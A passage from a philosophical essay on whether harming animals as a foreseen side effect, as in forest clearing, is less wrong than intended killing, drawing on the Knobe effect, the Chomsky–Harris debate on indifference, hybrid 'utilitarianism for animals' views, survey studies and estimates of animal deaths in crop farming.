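Knobe himself argues that moral considerations shape how people use the word "intentionally". He and the philosopher Dean Pettit later refined this explanation, proposing that people compare an agent's attitude to a side effect with the attitude they think he ought to have. We expect people to be reluctant to harm the environment, so an indifferent chairman seems too willing, and we call the harm intentional. We expect people to want to help the environment, so the same indifference doesn't seem willing enough for us to call the help intentional.

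Both versions support the earlier worry that people may condemn an act before they classify its harm as intended or only foreseen, which is a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. If we say that this person intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverts a trolley onto one man to save five only foresaw his death, we are classifying the deaths by whether we disapprove of the act.

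Other explanations threaten the doctrine less. According to Knobe, his critics Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept his findings about ordinary language but question how much these reveal about the concept of intentional action. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) list Edouard Machery's trade-off proposal among the competing accounts. It holds, roughly, that people regard a loss someone knowingly accepts for a benefit as something he brings about intentionally. But this chairman loses nothing he cares about when the environment is damaged, so respondents would have to count the damage as a loss on the environment's behalf.

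The simplest alternative explanation is that Knobe let people answer only yes or no. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* describes studies in which people could choose among several descriptions of what an agent had done. They seldom called a bad side effect intentional, and they distinguished causing it "knowingly" from causing it "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. I find this explanation fairly persuasive for the chairman, because "no" sounds like letting him off. If it is right, people do have the distinction that the doctrine needs, but they don't think that lack of intention excuses someone who knew and didn't care.

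The forest belongs to a company, and people may blame the company as well as its managers. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti adapted the experiment to groups and concluded that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups, not just to individuals.

These findings don't show whether people think indifference is as bad as malice, because the chairman in Knobe's stories neither wants to harm the environment nor regrets harming it.

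### Whether it is worse to be overlooked

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that indifference can be worse than malice. In a reply on an internet forum, he responded to the writer Samantha Power's contrast between setting out to destroy civilians and killing them unintentionally and reluctantly. He objected that it leaves out people who know they are killing civilians and don't think they are worth any concern. He called such killing "far more depraved" than an intentional massacre, because "you don't even care enough about them to intend to kill them". He said that when he walks down the street, he knows he will probably kill ants, but he doesn't intend to, since they don't matter to him.

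His example was the American bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, and he argued about it by email with the writer Sam Harris. In Harris and Chomsky (2015), in *The Limits of Discourse*, Chomsky maintains that the planners knew the bombing would cause enormous casualties, and that the victims probably numbered in the tens of thousands. Harris assumes that President Clinton believed the plant was making chemical weapons. The argument about indifference doesn't depend on who is right about that, and we can set it out as follows:

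1. The worst attitude to have towards people is the one that is furthest from recognising what they are.
2. Someone who murders people on purpose at least recognises that they are human.
3. Someone who kills people as a pedestrian kills ants does not.
4. So killing people from that kind of indifference shows a worse attitude than murdering them.

Another point supports Chomsky's side. A deliberate killer wants something, so his target may have some influence over what happens. The terror bomber, for example, has no reason to go on bombing once the government surrenders. People who die for lack of medicine have nothing that the planners want, so they can't bargain or give in. The animals in the forest can't persuade the company to stop by changing their behaviour either, because the company didn't consider their behaviour when it made its plan.

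This is a good reason to fear being overlooked, but it doesn't show that the person who overlooks us has the worse attitude. Premise 2 is too favourable to murderers. Someone who poisons rats has to think about where they run and what they like to eat, but this attention doesn't show the rats any respect. Quinn thought that being given a role in someone else's plan was an additional insult, whereas Chomsky treats it as partial recognition. Even full recognition may not count in the killer's favour. A man who understands what a child's life is worth, and kills the child for that reason, seems to have less excuse than a man who never understood it.

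The comparison with ants also affects how far the argument reaches. Few people think a pedestrian who steps on ants is depraved. The example is disturbing because it describes people who treat human beings the way most of us treat ants. To apply it to the forest, we would have to show that squirrels deserve more concern than ants usually get. If they do, the indifferent manager makes the same kind of mistake as Chomsky's planners, though perhaps a smaller one.

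Harris's best reply is a thought experiment about "perfect weapons", which could kill or disable a chosen person without harming anyone else. With such weapons, leaders who had killed bystanders only because their bombs were imprecise would stop, while leaders who wanted civilians dead would go on killing them.

We can imagine a bulldozer that fells the trees and sets every animal down unharmed in an equally good forest. The reluctant manager would pay a lot for one. The indifferent manager would use it if it were free, but not if it took an extra day. The malicious manager, who likes the thought of the animals dying, would pay to keep it off the site. So the reluctant manager values the animals' survival, the indifferent one gives it no value, and the malicious one counts it as a loss. Measured by the value each manager places on their survival, malice is further than indifference from the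 regard the animals are due. I think this is a better measure than how much a killer recognises about his victims.

The perfect weapon thought experiment distinguishes malice from other attitudes, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from regret, since indifferent and regretful killers would both spare the victims if doing so required no sacrifice. Harris tends to overlook this second distinction. He compares civilian deaths in war with the deaths that makers of roller coasters know will happen despite "rigorous safety precautions", but a maker who takes rigorous precautions is not indifferent. When Chomsky asked how Americans would react if al-Qaeda destroyed half their medicines, Harris imagined either humanitarians who blundered or fanatics who wanted millions to suffer, but Chomsky was asking about people who were neither.

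To tell an indifferent agent from a regretful one, we need to know what they do when sparing the victims requires a small sacrifice. Their own account of their motives won't help much. Chomsky points out that professions of good intentions carry no information, because even the worst regimes make them.

Harris, like Scanlon, thinks that harmful intent helps us predict what someone will do next. A malicious agent keeps pursuing its victims when they move, as the rancher does with the wild dogs. But the rancher leaves the tree frogs alone wherever he can reach the dogs without harming the frogs. An indifferent agent harms whoever happens to be in its way, and a company that keeps buying land may kill more animals than many ranchers combined. The same worry is behind the saying that an AI would neither hate nor love us. How dangerous an indifferent agent is depends mainly on how much it wants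 and how often others are in its way.

If two people kill the same number of victims for the same benefit, one from ill will and the other from indifference, the one who acts from ill will is usually more to blame. The indifferent killer can be more to blame when the benefits differ. A manager who clears a forest for a slightly larger bonus, without thinking about the animals, is much more to blame than a hunter who kills on purpose but dislikes it and has no other way to feed his children.

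Indifference is also easier to correct than ill will. A modest fine for clearing land in the nesting season would make the indifferent manager wait, because she gains nothing from the nestlings' deaths, while a manager who enjoyed killing them might pay it. But someone who cares about the animals would have to introduce the fine and have enough power over the company to collect it.

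## Whether the rule against using others protects animals

Quinn's ranking favours the managers over the hunter, because only the hunter uses the animals he harms. But Quinn had human victims in mind. If the rule against use protects only humans, the hunter's use of the deer doesn't count against him, and the hunt and the clearing differ only in their results. Several philosophers have taken the restriction to humans seriously, and some think most people already accept it.

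### One morality for people and another for animals

Robert Nozick described the position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarians think we should produce as much well-being as we can, no matter whose it is. Kantians think we may never treat a person merely as a means. On the combined position, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, except that we may not use or sacrifice humans for the benefit of others. We may use or sacrifice an animal if the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the loss. Philosophers now call such positions hybrid views. Nozick didn't wholly accept this one, and seems to have thought that animals might have some weaker protection.

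Thomson was less hesitant, denying in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that animals have a claim not to be killed. She thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), placed autonomous and rational beings under a morality of respect, and all or most animals under a morality of interests. Kahane and Caviola explain in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022) that only the morality of respect protects the beings it covers from being killed or used when that would have the best result.

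Kagan discusses a similar view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) and calls it restricted deontology, since deontological theories are those with constraints. He rejects the view but finds it intuitive. Most people object to killing one person to save five, but Kagan suspects that most of us would comfortably kill one rabbit to save five rabbits.

Killoren and Streiffer, in *Utilitarianism about Animals and the Moral Significance of Use* (2020), argue that a hybrid view underlies many common beliefs about zoos, pets, research and farming. For example, people who approve of a well-run zoo would be appalled by one that exhibited human beings, however happy those people were. They also examine the idea that using animals puts us in a special relationship with them. A farmer seems to owe her pigs food and shelter that she doesn't owe to wild boar. But here use gives the farmer extra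 duties while the pigs are alive, which is a different role from the one it has in Quinn's theory, and the hunter had no such relationship with the deer before he shot it.

On a hybrid view, the hunter must weigh the good the venison does against the harm of the deer's death, and the managers must do the same with the crops and the squirrels. It doesn't matter that only the hunter's plan involves the animals. The hunter may well have the better case, since his deer dies more quickly than a starving squirrel.

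Few people make this calculation, however. *Human beings and the other animals* points out that most of us think it wrong to torment or kill an animal for a trivial reason, but have traditionally accepted nearly any reason except malicious enjoyment. A utilitarian would ask whether the hunter could have eaten beans instead, and whether flowers for export are worth the lives of the animals in the forest. Someone who excuses both the hunter and the managers without asking these questions is not applying utilitarianism to animals.

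Strictly adding up gains and losses would also be very demanding, since it would require people to help animals whenever that did the most good. The article *‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’* argues that anyone who takes deontology for people seriously should reject this requirement. If something about persons protects them as victims, something about them should also allow them, as agents, not to do the most good. So the company would not have to turn its existing fields back into forest just because the animals would gain more than it lost. This permission covers only allowing harm, so it doesn't justify what the managers did if they killed the animals.

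### Regan's rights view and the reach of respect

Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) sets out the most famous theory that gives animals the rights hybrid views deny them. Regan argued that many animals are "subjects of a life", which means roughly that they have wants, memories and a welfare of their own. He held that such beings have inherent value and a right to respectful treatment. Harming them is, on the face of it, disrespectful, and Regan counted killing as harm, so he concluded that vegetarianism is obligatory. His subjects of a life include all normal mammals over a year old, but he allowed that utilitarianism might be appropriate for other sentient animals. So the deer and the adult squirrels in the forest would have rights, while the frogs might have only interests.

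Under Regan's theory, the managers' killing is no easier to justify than the hunter's, since both kill animals that have a right to respect. His rule for cases where some killing is unavoidable, roughly to harm the fewest, doesn't depend on whether the killer uses the victims either. To distinguish the managers from the hunter morally, we have to add something like Quinn's ranking to Regan's rights, and Tank and Thiele give two reasons to think the ranking applies to animals.

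Their first reason comes from the doctrine's standard cases, many of which concern pregnancy. In one, a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and the foetus dies as a side effect. In another, he crushes the skull of a foetus to save a woman in labour. Catholic moralists have traditionally permitted the first operation and forbidden the second. But a foetus can't understand what anyone intends towards it. If the distinction still protects a foetus, we can't exclude deer for lacking that understanding.

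This argument works against people who think that only beings who can understand an insult are protected from being used. It doesn't work against the people who developed the cases, because they protect the foetus as an innocent human being. They would have to explain why being human matters so much when the foetus has none of the abilities that usually distinguish us from deer, but many of them have an answer, such as that it has a human soul. Others would say that crushing the foetus's skull is permissible, and could conclude that the doctrine was wrong to protect foetuses in this way rather than that it should also protect deer.

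Tank and Thiele's other reason is that respect is central both to Regan's theory and to Quinn's defence of his ranking. Quinn objected to treating victims as if they were there for the killer's purposes, and a hunter can treat a deer that way whether or not the deer would mind. But the two theories may not mean the same thing by respect. Squirrels have aims, such as storing acorns, but they probably don't decide what their lives should serve. So if using someone is wrong because it overrides her own decision about that, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a squirrel this way. If it is wrong because it treats another's life as material, squirrels can be wronged as clearly as people can. Tank and Thiele leave a full justification to another paper, and it would have to settle which of these reasons the rule rests on.

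Kant's followers disagree about animals too. Kant himself thought we may use animals as mere means, though he condemned cruelty to them. *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* grants that his ban on torture holds even when nobody owns the animal and no third party suffers, but objects that his defenders have not given a satisfactory argument for letting humans cage, kill or harm animals for human purposes. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* goes further and argues from Kant's philosophy that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong.

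### Autonomy and commitment

Defenders of a hybrid view need a difference between humans and animals that would explain why constraints protect only humans. Autonomy is the obvious candidate. Kagan describes autonomous beings as having preferences about how their lives should go and being able to act on them. He thinks people have much more autonomy than animals, because people have plans for next year and the next decade, and preferences about everything from careers to breakfast.

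However, a woman of eighty has less future to plan for than she had at twenty, and a monk who wants only to pray has fewer preferences than most people. Neither seems less autonomous, and few people think we may kill them more readily to save others. Kagan himself objects to hybrid views because the properties that might justify them come in degrees. If autonomy is what protects us and a chimpanzee has some of it, the chimpanzee should have some protection.

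A defender could grant that animals are as autonomous as we are and argue that only human autonomy matters in the right way:

1. Something is good in itself for a being only if that being is able to value it.
2. Animals can't value their own autonomy, because they have no concept of it.
3. If an animal's autonomy is not good for the animal, it has no moral value in itself.
4. Humans can value their autonomy, and its value is of a kind that we may not destroy even to preserve more of it.
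5. So constraints protect humans and not animals.

Newborn babies have no concept of autonomy either, so the argument seems to leave them unprotected. Premise 1 also conflicts with the common belief that health is good for a tree. Premise 2 is doubtful if struggling to keep something can be a way of valuing it, as when an animal struggles in a snare. Premise 4 needs the most defence. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we should be reluctant to destroy a valuable thing, such as a fine statue, just to replace it with a slightly better one. Many people feel this much more strongly about human lives. But many would also say that a friend is irreplaceable, and pigs seem to have friends. The defender must show that autonomy can't be traded in this way while everything good in a pig's life can.

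Another defence holds that everyone is entitled to be treated at least as well as a utilitarian would treat them, unless they are deeply committed to a principle that requires otherwise. For example, we may help a saint who has devoted her life to self-sacrifice give up far more than others gain by it. Most people regard themselves as more than tools for others. If they are consistent, they must also object to the killing of another person to save them. So if five people will die unless we kill one, their principles allow us to let them die. Pigs have no such principles, so five pigs are entitled to have us kill one pig to save them.

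This is ingenious, but it has strange results. The five people may be begging for help, and it would be odd to tell them that respect for their commitments requires us to ignore them. Someone who kills one to save five may also think that the one matters for his own sake, but that the others matter just as much and outnumber him. The worst problem arises when the beneficiaries are animals. On this account, a person is protected by the commitments of those he could be used to save, and pigs have no commitments. So if we could save an enormous number of pigs by pushing a man in front of a trolley, they would be entitled to the push. Almost nobody who favours a hybrid view would accept that.

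Neither defence gives a good reason for a sharp line between humans and animals. There may be one, and someone could still accept the line as a basic moral conviction, which is what Quinn's objection to using people seemed to be.

### Weaker protection instead of none

Kagan thinks that people who believe in constraints should extend them to animals but make them weaker. On his view, the strength of a right is how much good it takes to outweigh it. A deer could have a right not to be killed that a family's hunger would outweigh, though the same hunger would not outweigh a person's right. A hunter would then need a stronger reason to kill the deer than a utilitarian would require, but a much weaker one than he would need to kill a person.

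According to Kahane and Caviola, this is closer to ordinary moral opinion than any hybrid view. They rely on ten studies that Caviola, Kahane and colleagues reported in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020). In the first, 905 American adults read about a virus that was about to kill 100 individuals. The only way to save them was to find a vaccine by infecting 10 healthy ones, which would die. Each participant read about either humans or one of five kinds of animal, and the 10 and the 100 always belonged to the same species. Participants rated the killing from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They then gave the smallest number saved that would make it permissible to kill the 10, or answered that it was never right. The table gives the average ratings, the share who answered "never", and the median number required.

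| Species | Average rating | Never right | Median number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

People were clearly more willing to sacrifice animals than humans. But they still required more animals to be saved than a simple utilitarian count would, on which saving 11 pigs justifies killing 10. Among those who gave a number, the average needed to justify killing 10, adjusted for extreme answers, was 51 for pigs, 64 for pandas and 201 for humans. Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people think constraints protect both animals and humans, and that these constraints weaken as the victim's moral status falls.

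A smaller study of 113 people supports them. It compared answers to dilemmas in which a killing would save more lives than it took with answers to dilemmas in which it would take more lives than it saved. This let the researchers estimate people's reluctance to harm separately from their wish for the best outcome. Reluctance was 1.15 standard deviations weaker when the victims were pigs rather than humans, but the wish for the best outcome didn't differ significantly. So people seem to reason about pigs the same way they reason about humans, but with less reluctance to kill them.

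Defenders of hybrid views can dispute this interpretation. They need only say that killing 10 pigs to save 100 is right on balance, not absolutely right, so a middling rating doesn't count against them. Caviola and colleagues also asked people about destroying 10 paintings or chairs to prevent the destruction of 100. The average rating was 5.83, and 155 of 177 participants answered below 7. The researchers think people may hold very weak constraints even for objects, though they allow that noise could explain part of the result. These ratings seem more likely to reflect reluctance to use the end of the scale than a belief that objects have rights.

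The numbers people required are harder for the hybrid view to explain. Some participants may have doubted that the vaccine would work or worried about where such experiments would lead, and a utilitarian with these doubts would also want more than 11 pigs saved. The story mentioned 100 animals at risk, which may have influenced people's answers. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons, so the study can't rule out these explanations.

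The disagreement among participants also makes it hard to say what "people" think. Between a quarter and two-fifths said that killing 10 animals was never right, however many others it would save. This fits neither a hybrid view nor weak constraints. In another of the studies, 80% of 142 people said it was right to kill 10 pigs to save 100 pigs, and 18% said no number of pigs saved could justify it. Kahane and Caviola accept that their view doesn't capture the vast majority of moral intuitions, although they think it has more support than its rivals.

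### Zebras on the track

The 10 healthy animals in the vaccine story die as a means, since the researchers need to infect them to find the vaccine. People's responses to the story might show how they feel about using animals, but not whether they would mind less if the same animals died as a side effect. We need a study that varies both the victims' species and whether their deaths are a means to the rescue or a side effect of it.

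The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, in which 400 people each judged one of four trolley cases. The victim was a human or a zebra, and the five who could be saved were of the same species. The agent either diverted the trolley onto the victim or pushed the victim off a footbridge to stop it. On the same scale of 1 to 7, diverting the trolley onto a zebra scored 5.03 and pushing the zebra scored 3.95. For human victims, the scores were 4.19 and 2.86. The gap between the two methods was about 1.1 points for zebras and 1.3 for humans, and these gaps did not differ significantly.

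If people objected more to using a victim than to killing one as a side effect because of the victim's role in the rescue, that gap would be almost as large for zebras as for people. But the footbridge case also involves pushing, and earlier studies with human victims suggest that personal force accounts for a large part of the gap. An experiment that put a zebra on Thomson's loop would help, because the bystander would need the zebra's body but wouldn't have to push it, though nobody seems to have published one.

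Caviola and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets that tested a side-effect case with live animals. Participants believed that five mice in a cage would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button that sent the current to a cage with one mouse. Of those who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% who said they would in a hypothetical version. But the experiment had no version in which participants had to use the one mouse to save the others.

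Other research suggests that when people think about animals, they care more about suffering than about death. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies, with 472 participants in total, in which people judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims, the difference was much smaller or reversed. If the participants were right about animals, the managers can't take much comfort from having used nobody, because the suffering of the animals that starve matters whether or not anyone needed it.

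The moral gap people see between humans and animals may be partly prejudice. Kahane and Caviola report a version of the vaccine case in which one group judged whether it was permissible to kill 10 puppies to save 100 puppies, and another judged the same sacrifice among human patients who had permanently lost the capacity for pleasure and pain. The second group found the sacrifice less permissible, with an average rating of 3.10 against 3.80, although participants rated the puppies as more capable of suffering. In a study of 249 children aged six to ten, 71% would save 100 dogs over one human, while 61% of adults would save the human. Kahane and Caviola conclude that a defensible version of the idea that humans matter more would put animals considerably closer to us than most people do, though they don't think this evidence discredits the idea entirely.

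### How much the managers gain by not using the animals

The managers' claim that they use no animals matters only to the extent that using animals requires extra justification. If we could measure the benefit of a killing and the loss to the animals on one scale, a hybrid view would permit both the hunt and the clearing whenever the benefit was greater than the loss, so the claim would make no difference.

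Now suppose instead that killing animals as a side effect is justified only if the benefit is at least three times the loss, and killing them by using them only if it is at least five times the loss. If the crops are worth four times what the animals lose, the company may clear the forest, but a hunter may not kill the same number of animals for the same benefit. If the crops are worth only twice the loss, the company may not clear the forest, even though it uses no animals. If the crops are worth six times the loss, the company may clear the forest, and the benefit would be enough to justify using the animals too.

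These numbers are invented, and the vaccine study doesn't provide real ones. Half of those who gave a number for pigs wanted at least five saved for each one killed, but part of that requirement may come from a reluctance to kill pigs at all, which would apply to the managers too. Only the rest would be an objection specific to using pigs, and nobody has measured it.

People often hold two beliefs about animals that do not fit together. They think it is fine to raise pigs for meat that nobody needs, and that a company that clears a forest is less to blame than a hunter because the company meant the animals no harm. If animals have little or no protection against being used, the fact that the company did not use them is a poor excuse. If that protection is strong, the company has a better excuse, but pig farming needs a far better justification than most farms could offer.

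This matters even more if the company is growing soya to feed pigs. The managers can point out that they have no use for the squirrels, but they have cleared the forest to supply someone who uses pigs. If using animals is seriously wrong, that casts doubt on the good that was supposed to justify the squirrels' deaths.

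## What a side-effect killing must still satisfy to be justified

Even managers who use no animals need a purpose good enough to justify the deaths, and growing feed for a pig farm may not be one. Critics and defenders of double effect agree on this. Any plausible version of the doctrine requires the harm to be proportionate and no greater than necessary, and so does the principle about war proposed by Scanlon, a critic of the doctrine. Both sides would therefore ask what the company is growing and whether it could have grown it with fewer deaths.

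Only the good that the clearing adds counts in its favour. If the people who will eat the crop would otherwise starve, the company can weigh their lives against the animals' lives. If they would otherwise buy grain from abroad for slightly more, it can count only the money saved. Besides the number of deaths, the managers have to consider how much each animal suffers and how much life it loses. An animal that starves over three weeks suffers more than one that a machine kills at once, and an animal that would have died that winter anyway loses less than one with years ahead of it.

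### Accepting costs to reduce the harm

Walzer thought the traditional conditions let soldiers off too easily, because an officer can nearly always say he didn't want the civilians dead. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he therefore also required soldiers to try to spare civilians, even at some sacrifice to themselves.

Walzer takes one example from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Soldiers searching cellars for Germans were safest if they threw their bombs in first and looked afterwards. In a village where civilians were sheltering, Richards and another man shouted down the steps before throwing anything, although this warned any Germans below. They had shouted twice and were about to throw when a young woman came up. If they had thrown without shouting, they would have killed her without intending to, and Walzer thought they would have done wrong.

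For the managers, reducing the harm means spending money, not risking their lives. Walzer required soldiers to accept risk up to roughly the point where any more would doom the operation or make its losses too heavy to repeat. By analogy, the company would have to keep spending until the farm was barely worth planting. Few people would ask that much for squirrels, and anyone who thinks that constraints protect animals less strongly than humans can set a lower limit. But the indifferent manager, who won't wait a week for the nests to empty, spends nothing and so falls short of even a low limit.

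Some of the burden may fall on other people. If the company leaves a tenth of the land as forest, it loses about a tenth of the harvest, and if the crop is meant for hungry people, they have less to eat. Walzer's soldiers took the risk themselves. A company that wanted to bear the burden itself would look for measures it could pay for out of its profit, such as buying more expensive land that somebody else cleared long ago.

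Which land is cleared probably matters more than how it is cleared. If clearing starts only after the young birds can fly, fewer birds die in the nest, but the survivors still have to find somewhere to live, and other birds may already occupy the woods nearby. Driving animals out ahead of the bulldozers has the same drawback.

### Repairing a justified harm

Mangan's conditions cover only what a person may do, not what she owes afterwards. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is justified, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. Similarly, managers with a good enough reason for the clearing might still owe something for the deaths.

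Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) contains the best-known attempt to build this into an ethics of wild habitat. Taylor held that all wild living things, including plants, have the same inherent worth as humans, so he needed principles for cases where human interests conflict with theirs. Where the human interests were ones people could live without, he ruled out pursuits such as sport hunting and the ivory trade, which he thought expressed an exploitative attitude. He distinguished these from pursuits that harm wild things only through their consequences, such as building a museum, an airport or a dam on wild land.

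Taylor's principle of minimum wrong applies to the museum and the airport. People may go ahead only if the project matters so much to them that they would still want it after learning what it would destroy and adopting an attitude of respect for nature. They must also carry it out in the way that involves the fewest wrongs to wild living things. Taylor did not add up benefits and subtract harms, and he thought that even the least harmful way wrongs the organisms it kills. He therefore added a principle of restitutive justice, which requires people who have caused such harm to make up for it in proportion to its size, for example by protecting or restoring wild land elsewhere.

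Taylor's distinction between sport hunting and building an airport is close to the distinction between intended harm and a foreseen side effect. But in his theory, not intending the harm excuses the airport's builders much less than people usually hope. They still have to show that the project matters enough, find the least harmful design, and compensate for the harm they cause.

Restoring 100 hectares of degraded land can't compensate the squirrels the company killed, because different squirrels will live there, perhaps decades later. Taylor accepted that the benefit would go to other organisms and to whole biological communities, which suits a theory about respect for nature better than one about what we owe to each animal. Restoration is still a useful test, because a company that would drop its plan if it had to replace the forest probably didn't think the crop was worth a forest. Some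 governments make such replacement a condition of a permit, but developers may then treat it as a fee and stop looking for other sites.

### Counting deaths in fields

Weighing deaths requires knowing roughly how many there are. The best-known dispute about this began when the animal scientist Steven Davis asked Tom Regan why killing a field mouse for bread is better than killing a pig for pork. According to Davis (2001), *Least Harm Principle suggests humans should eat beef, lamb, dairy*, Regan answered that we should choose the food that causes the least harm to the fewest animals, and Davis replied that this food might be beef.

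He began with studies that found mortality around harvest of 52% among mice in English grain fields and 77% among rats in Hawaiian sugarcane. In the revised version of his argument, *The least harm principle may require that humans consume a diet containing* (2003), he used 60% and assumed 25 animals per hectare, which gave 15 deaths per hectare each year, up from his 2001 figure of 10. He had no data for grazing land and assumed half the crop rate because tractors cross pastures less often.

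The United States has about 120 million hectares of harvested cropland. If farmers used all of it to grow plants for people, Davis's rate would imply 1.8 billion animal deaths a year. If they grazed cattle on half of it, 1.35 billion animals would die in the fields and about 74 million cattle would be killed, which is still fewer in total.

Matheny (2003), in *Least Harm*, objected that Davis should have compared deaths per person fed, not total deaths, because pasture produces much less food than cropland. Lamey, in *Food Fight! Davis vs. Regan on the ethics of eating beef* (2007), sets out Matheny's figures. Producing 1,000 kilograms of protein a year takes one hectare of soy and corn, 2.6 hectares of pasture for dairy cows, or 10 hectares for grass-fed beef cattle. An adult needs about 20 kilograms a year. Using Davis's own death rates, someone who eats only plants would kill 0.3 field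 animals a year, someone who also drinks milk 0.39, and someone who gets the protein from grass-fed beef 1.5.

Matheny's calculation seems to be a decisive answer to Davis for land that could grow crops. But Lamey points out that some pasture can't support crops, and the calculation doesn't show how that land should be used.

Lamey disputed the 52% death rate. The English researchers had fitted 33 mice with radio collars, and the combine harvester killed one of them. Owls and weasels probably took nearly all the other mice counted as deaths in the following week, when the crop no longer hid them. Lamey argued that Regan doesn't hold us responsible for what predators do, so the relevant rate is 3%, or 0.75 deaths per hectare.

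Leaving out animals that died of hunger or predation is easier to defend for the wheat field than for the forest. On Woollard's account, it matters whose resources protected the victim, so the farmer seems to have allowed the owls to take the mice, since he had planted the cover he later removed. His defence is weaker on McMahan's account, because the ripe crop was already sheltering the mice without further help. Neither account excuses the company that cleared the forest, since it didn't provide the trees. If the managers left out these deaths, they would be leaving out most of the animals they killed.

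In his other reply, Lamey accused Davis of assuming that accidental killing is as bad as deliberate killing, and compared the difference to that between manslaughter and murder. But "accidental" is the wrong word for the harvest, because a farmer who has harvested for twenty years expects to kill some mice, unlike a driver who happens to hit a deer. The farmer's excuse has to be that the deaths are a side effect, and Tank and Thiele used Quinn's classification to argue that they are.

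On Davis's totals, switching half the cropland to cattle would prevent 450 million side-effect deaths and add 74 million intended ones. To prefer growing crops everywhere because of intention alone, we would have to count one intended death as worse than six side-effect deaths. Some people may be willing to do that, but Quinn ranks the two kinds of killing without saying how much worse one is. With Matheny's correction, we don't need to weigh them against each other, because growing plants causes fewer deaths of both kinds.

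### How uncertain the numbers are

Fischer and Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, found very little evidence on how many animals die in crop farming. The studies they found documented at most 31 deaths from farm machinery, and 17 of those were Hawaiian rats killed by a harvesting method that nobody now uses. In a study of Argentinian grain fields, mice disappeared from the crop after harvest and appeared in the field borders, which suggests they had moved.

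The highest estimate came from the palaeontologist Michael Archer, who calculated that Australian grain farmers kill at least 100 mice per hectare each year by poisoning them during mouse plagues. He assumed 500 mice per hectare in a plague, a plague every four years, and poison that kills 80%. Averaging this with Davis's 15 and multiplying by American cropland gives 7.3 billion deaths a year, a figure Fischer and Lamey present but reject as "clearly too high". Archer had assumed that every field has a plague every four years, but at most about 2.3% of Australian grain land has one in a given year.

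Fischer and Lamey's corrected figure is 1.27 deaths per hectare, but their correction seems to adjust for the rarity of plagues twice, because Archer had already divided by four. If farmers kill 400 mice on each plagued hectare and 2.3% of hectares are plagued, the average is about nine deaths per hectare.

| Estimate | Deaths per hectare per year |
|---|---|
| Davis, crops | 15 |
| Davis, grazing (assumed) | 7.5 |
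| Lamey, grain harvest without predation | 0.75 |
| Archer, poisoned mice in Australian grain | 100 |
| Archer's figure as Fischer and Lamey correct it | 1.27 |
| The same, allowing for rarity only once | about 9 |

Fischer and Lamey average their corrected figure of 1.27 deaths per hectare with the harvest figure that leaves out predation, and get roughly one death per hectare, or 127.5 million a year in the United States. Using nine instead of 1.27 would give about five per hectare. These averages also mix side effects with eliminative killing, because the farmers poisoned Archer's mice on purpose.

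The totals depend more on philosophical choices than on arithmetic. If insects count, even cautious assumptions about how many are sentient add at least 20,000 deaths per hectare. If only the farmer's direct killings count, the number falls to about one. Fischer and Lamey also ask whether double effect excuses the farmer or only the people who buy the bread. Some farmers want predators to thin out the mice, and a farmer who harvests partly for that reason can't call those deaths a side effect, although his customers can.

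Even Davis's rate is small compared with the number of animals killed for an ordinary diet. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing animal suffering, calculates in *Crop cultivation and wild animals* that it comes to about 7.5 mice a year for each American. The average American who eats meat consumes about 30 land animals and 225 fish a year.

### Three uses for the same forest

Clearing a forest kills far more animals per hectare than one harvest does. In a 2003 report for WWF Australia, Harold Cogger and colleagues estimated that clearing native vegetation in Queensland was killing about 100 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year. They used a clearing rate of around 450,000 hectares a year, so this comes to a little over 200 animals per hectare, about nine in ten of them reptiles. They assumed that every animal on cleared land dies, which may slightly overstate the deaths, but they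 left out frogs and insects. The numbers will differ for other forests.

At that rate, about 20,000 animals would die on the company's 100 hectares, perhaps 2,000 of them birds and mammals. Suppose the company is choosing between growing soy and corn for people to eat, raising beef cattle on grass, and building a golf course. The managers' attitude to the animals is the same in each case.

At Matheny's yields, the soy and corn would supply protein for 5,000 adults every year. Spread over twenty years, the animal deaths from clearing would add 0.2 per adult per year to the 0.3 that he attributed to fieldwork. If those people have no other source of protein and no other land, the case for clearing is strong, and even someone who believes that constraints protect animals quite strongly could accept it.

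The case for clearing the forest is much weaker if there is abandoned pasture twenty kilometres away. The crop is just as valuable, but the company could grow it without killing most of these animals. It would need to show that the old pasture was unsuitable, or so expensive to use that people would go hungry. A higher profit on the forest land isn't enough, because Walzer requires the agent to accept a cost.

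As pasture for beef cattle, the same land would supply protein for only 500 adults. Clearing it would cause two deaths per adult fed per year over twenty years, ten times as many as for crops, not counting the cattle. The company could feed those 500 people by clearing ten hectares for crops instead of 100 for pasture. Taylor recommended a vegetarian diet partly because it leaves more land for wild creatures.

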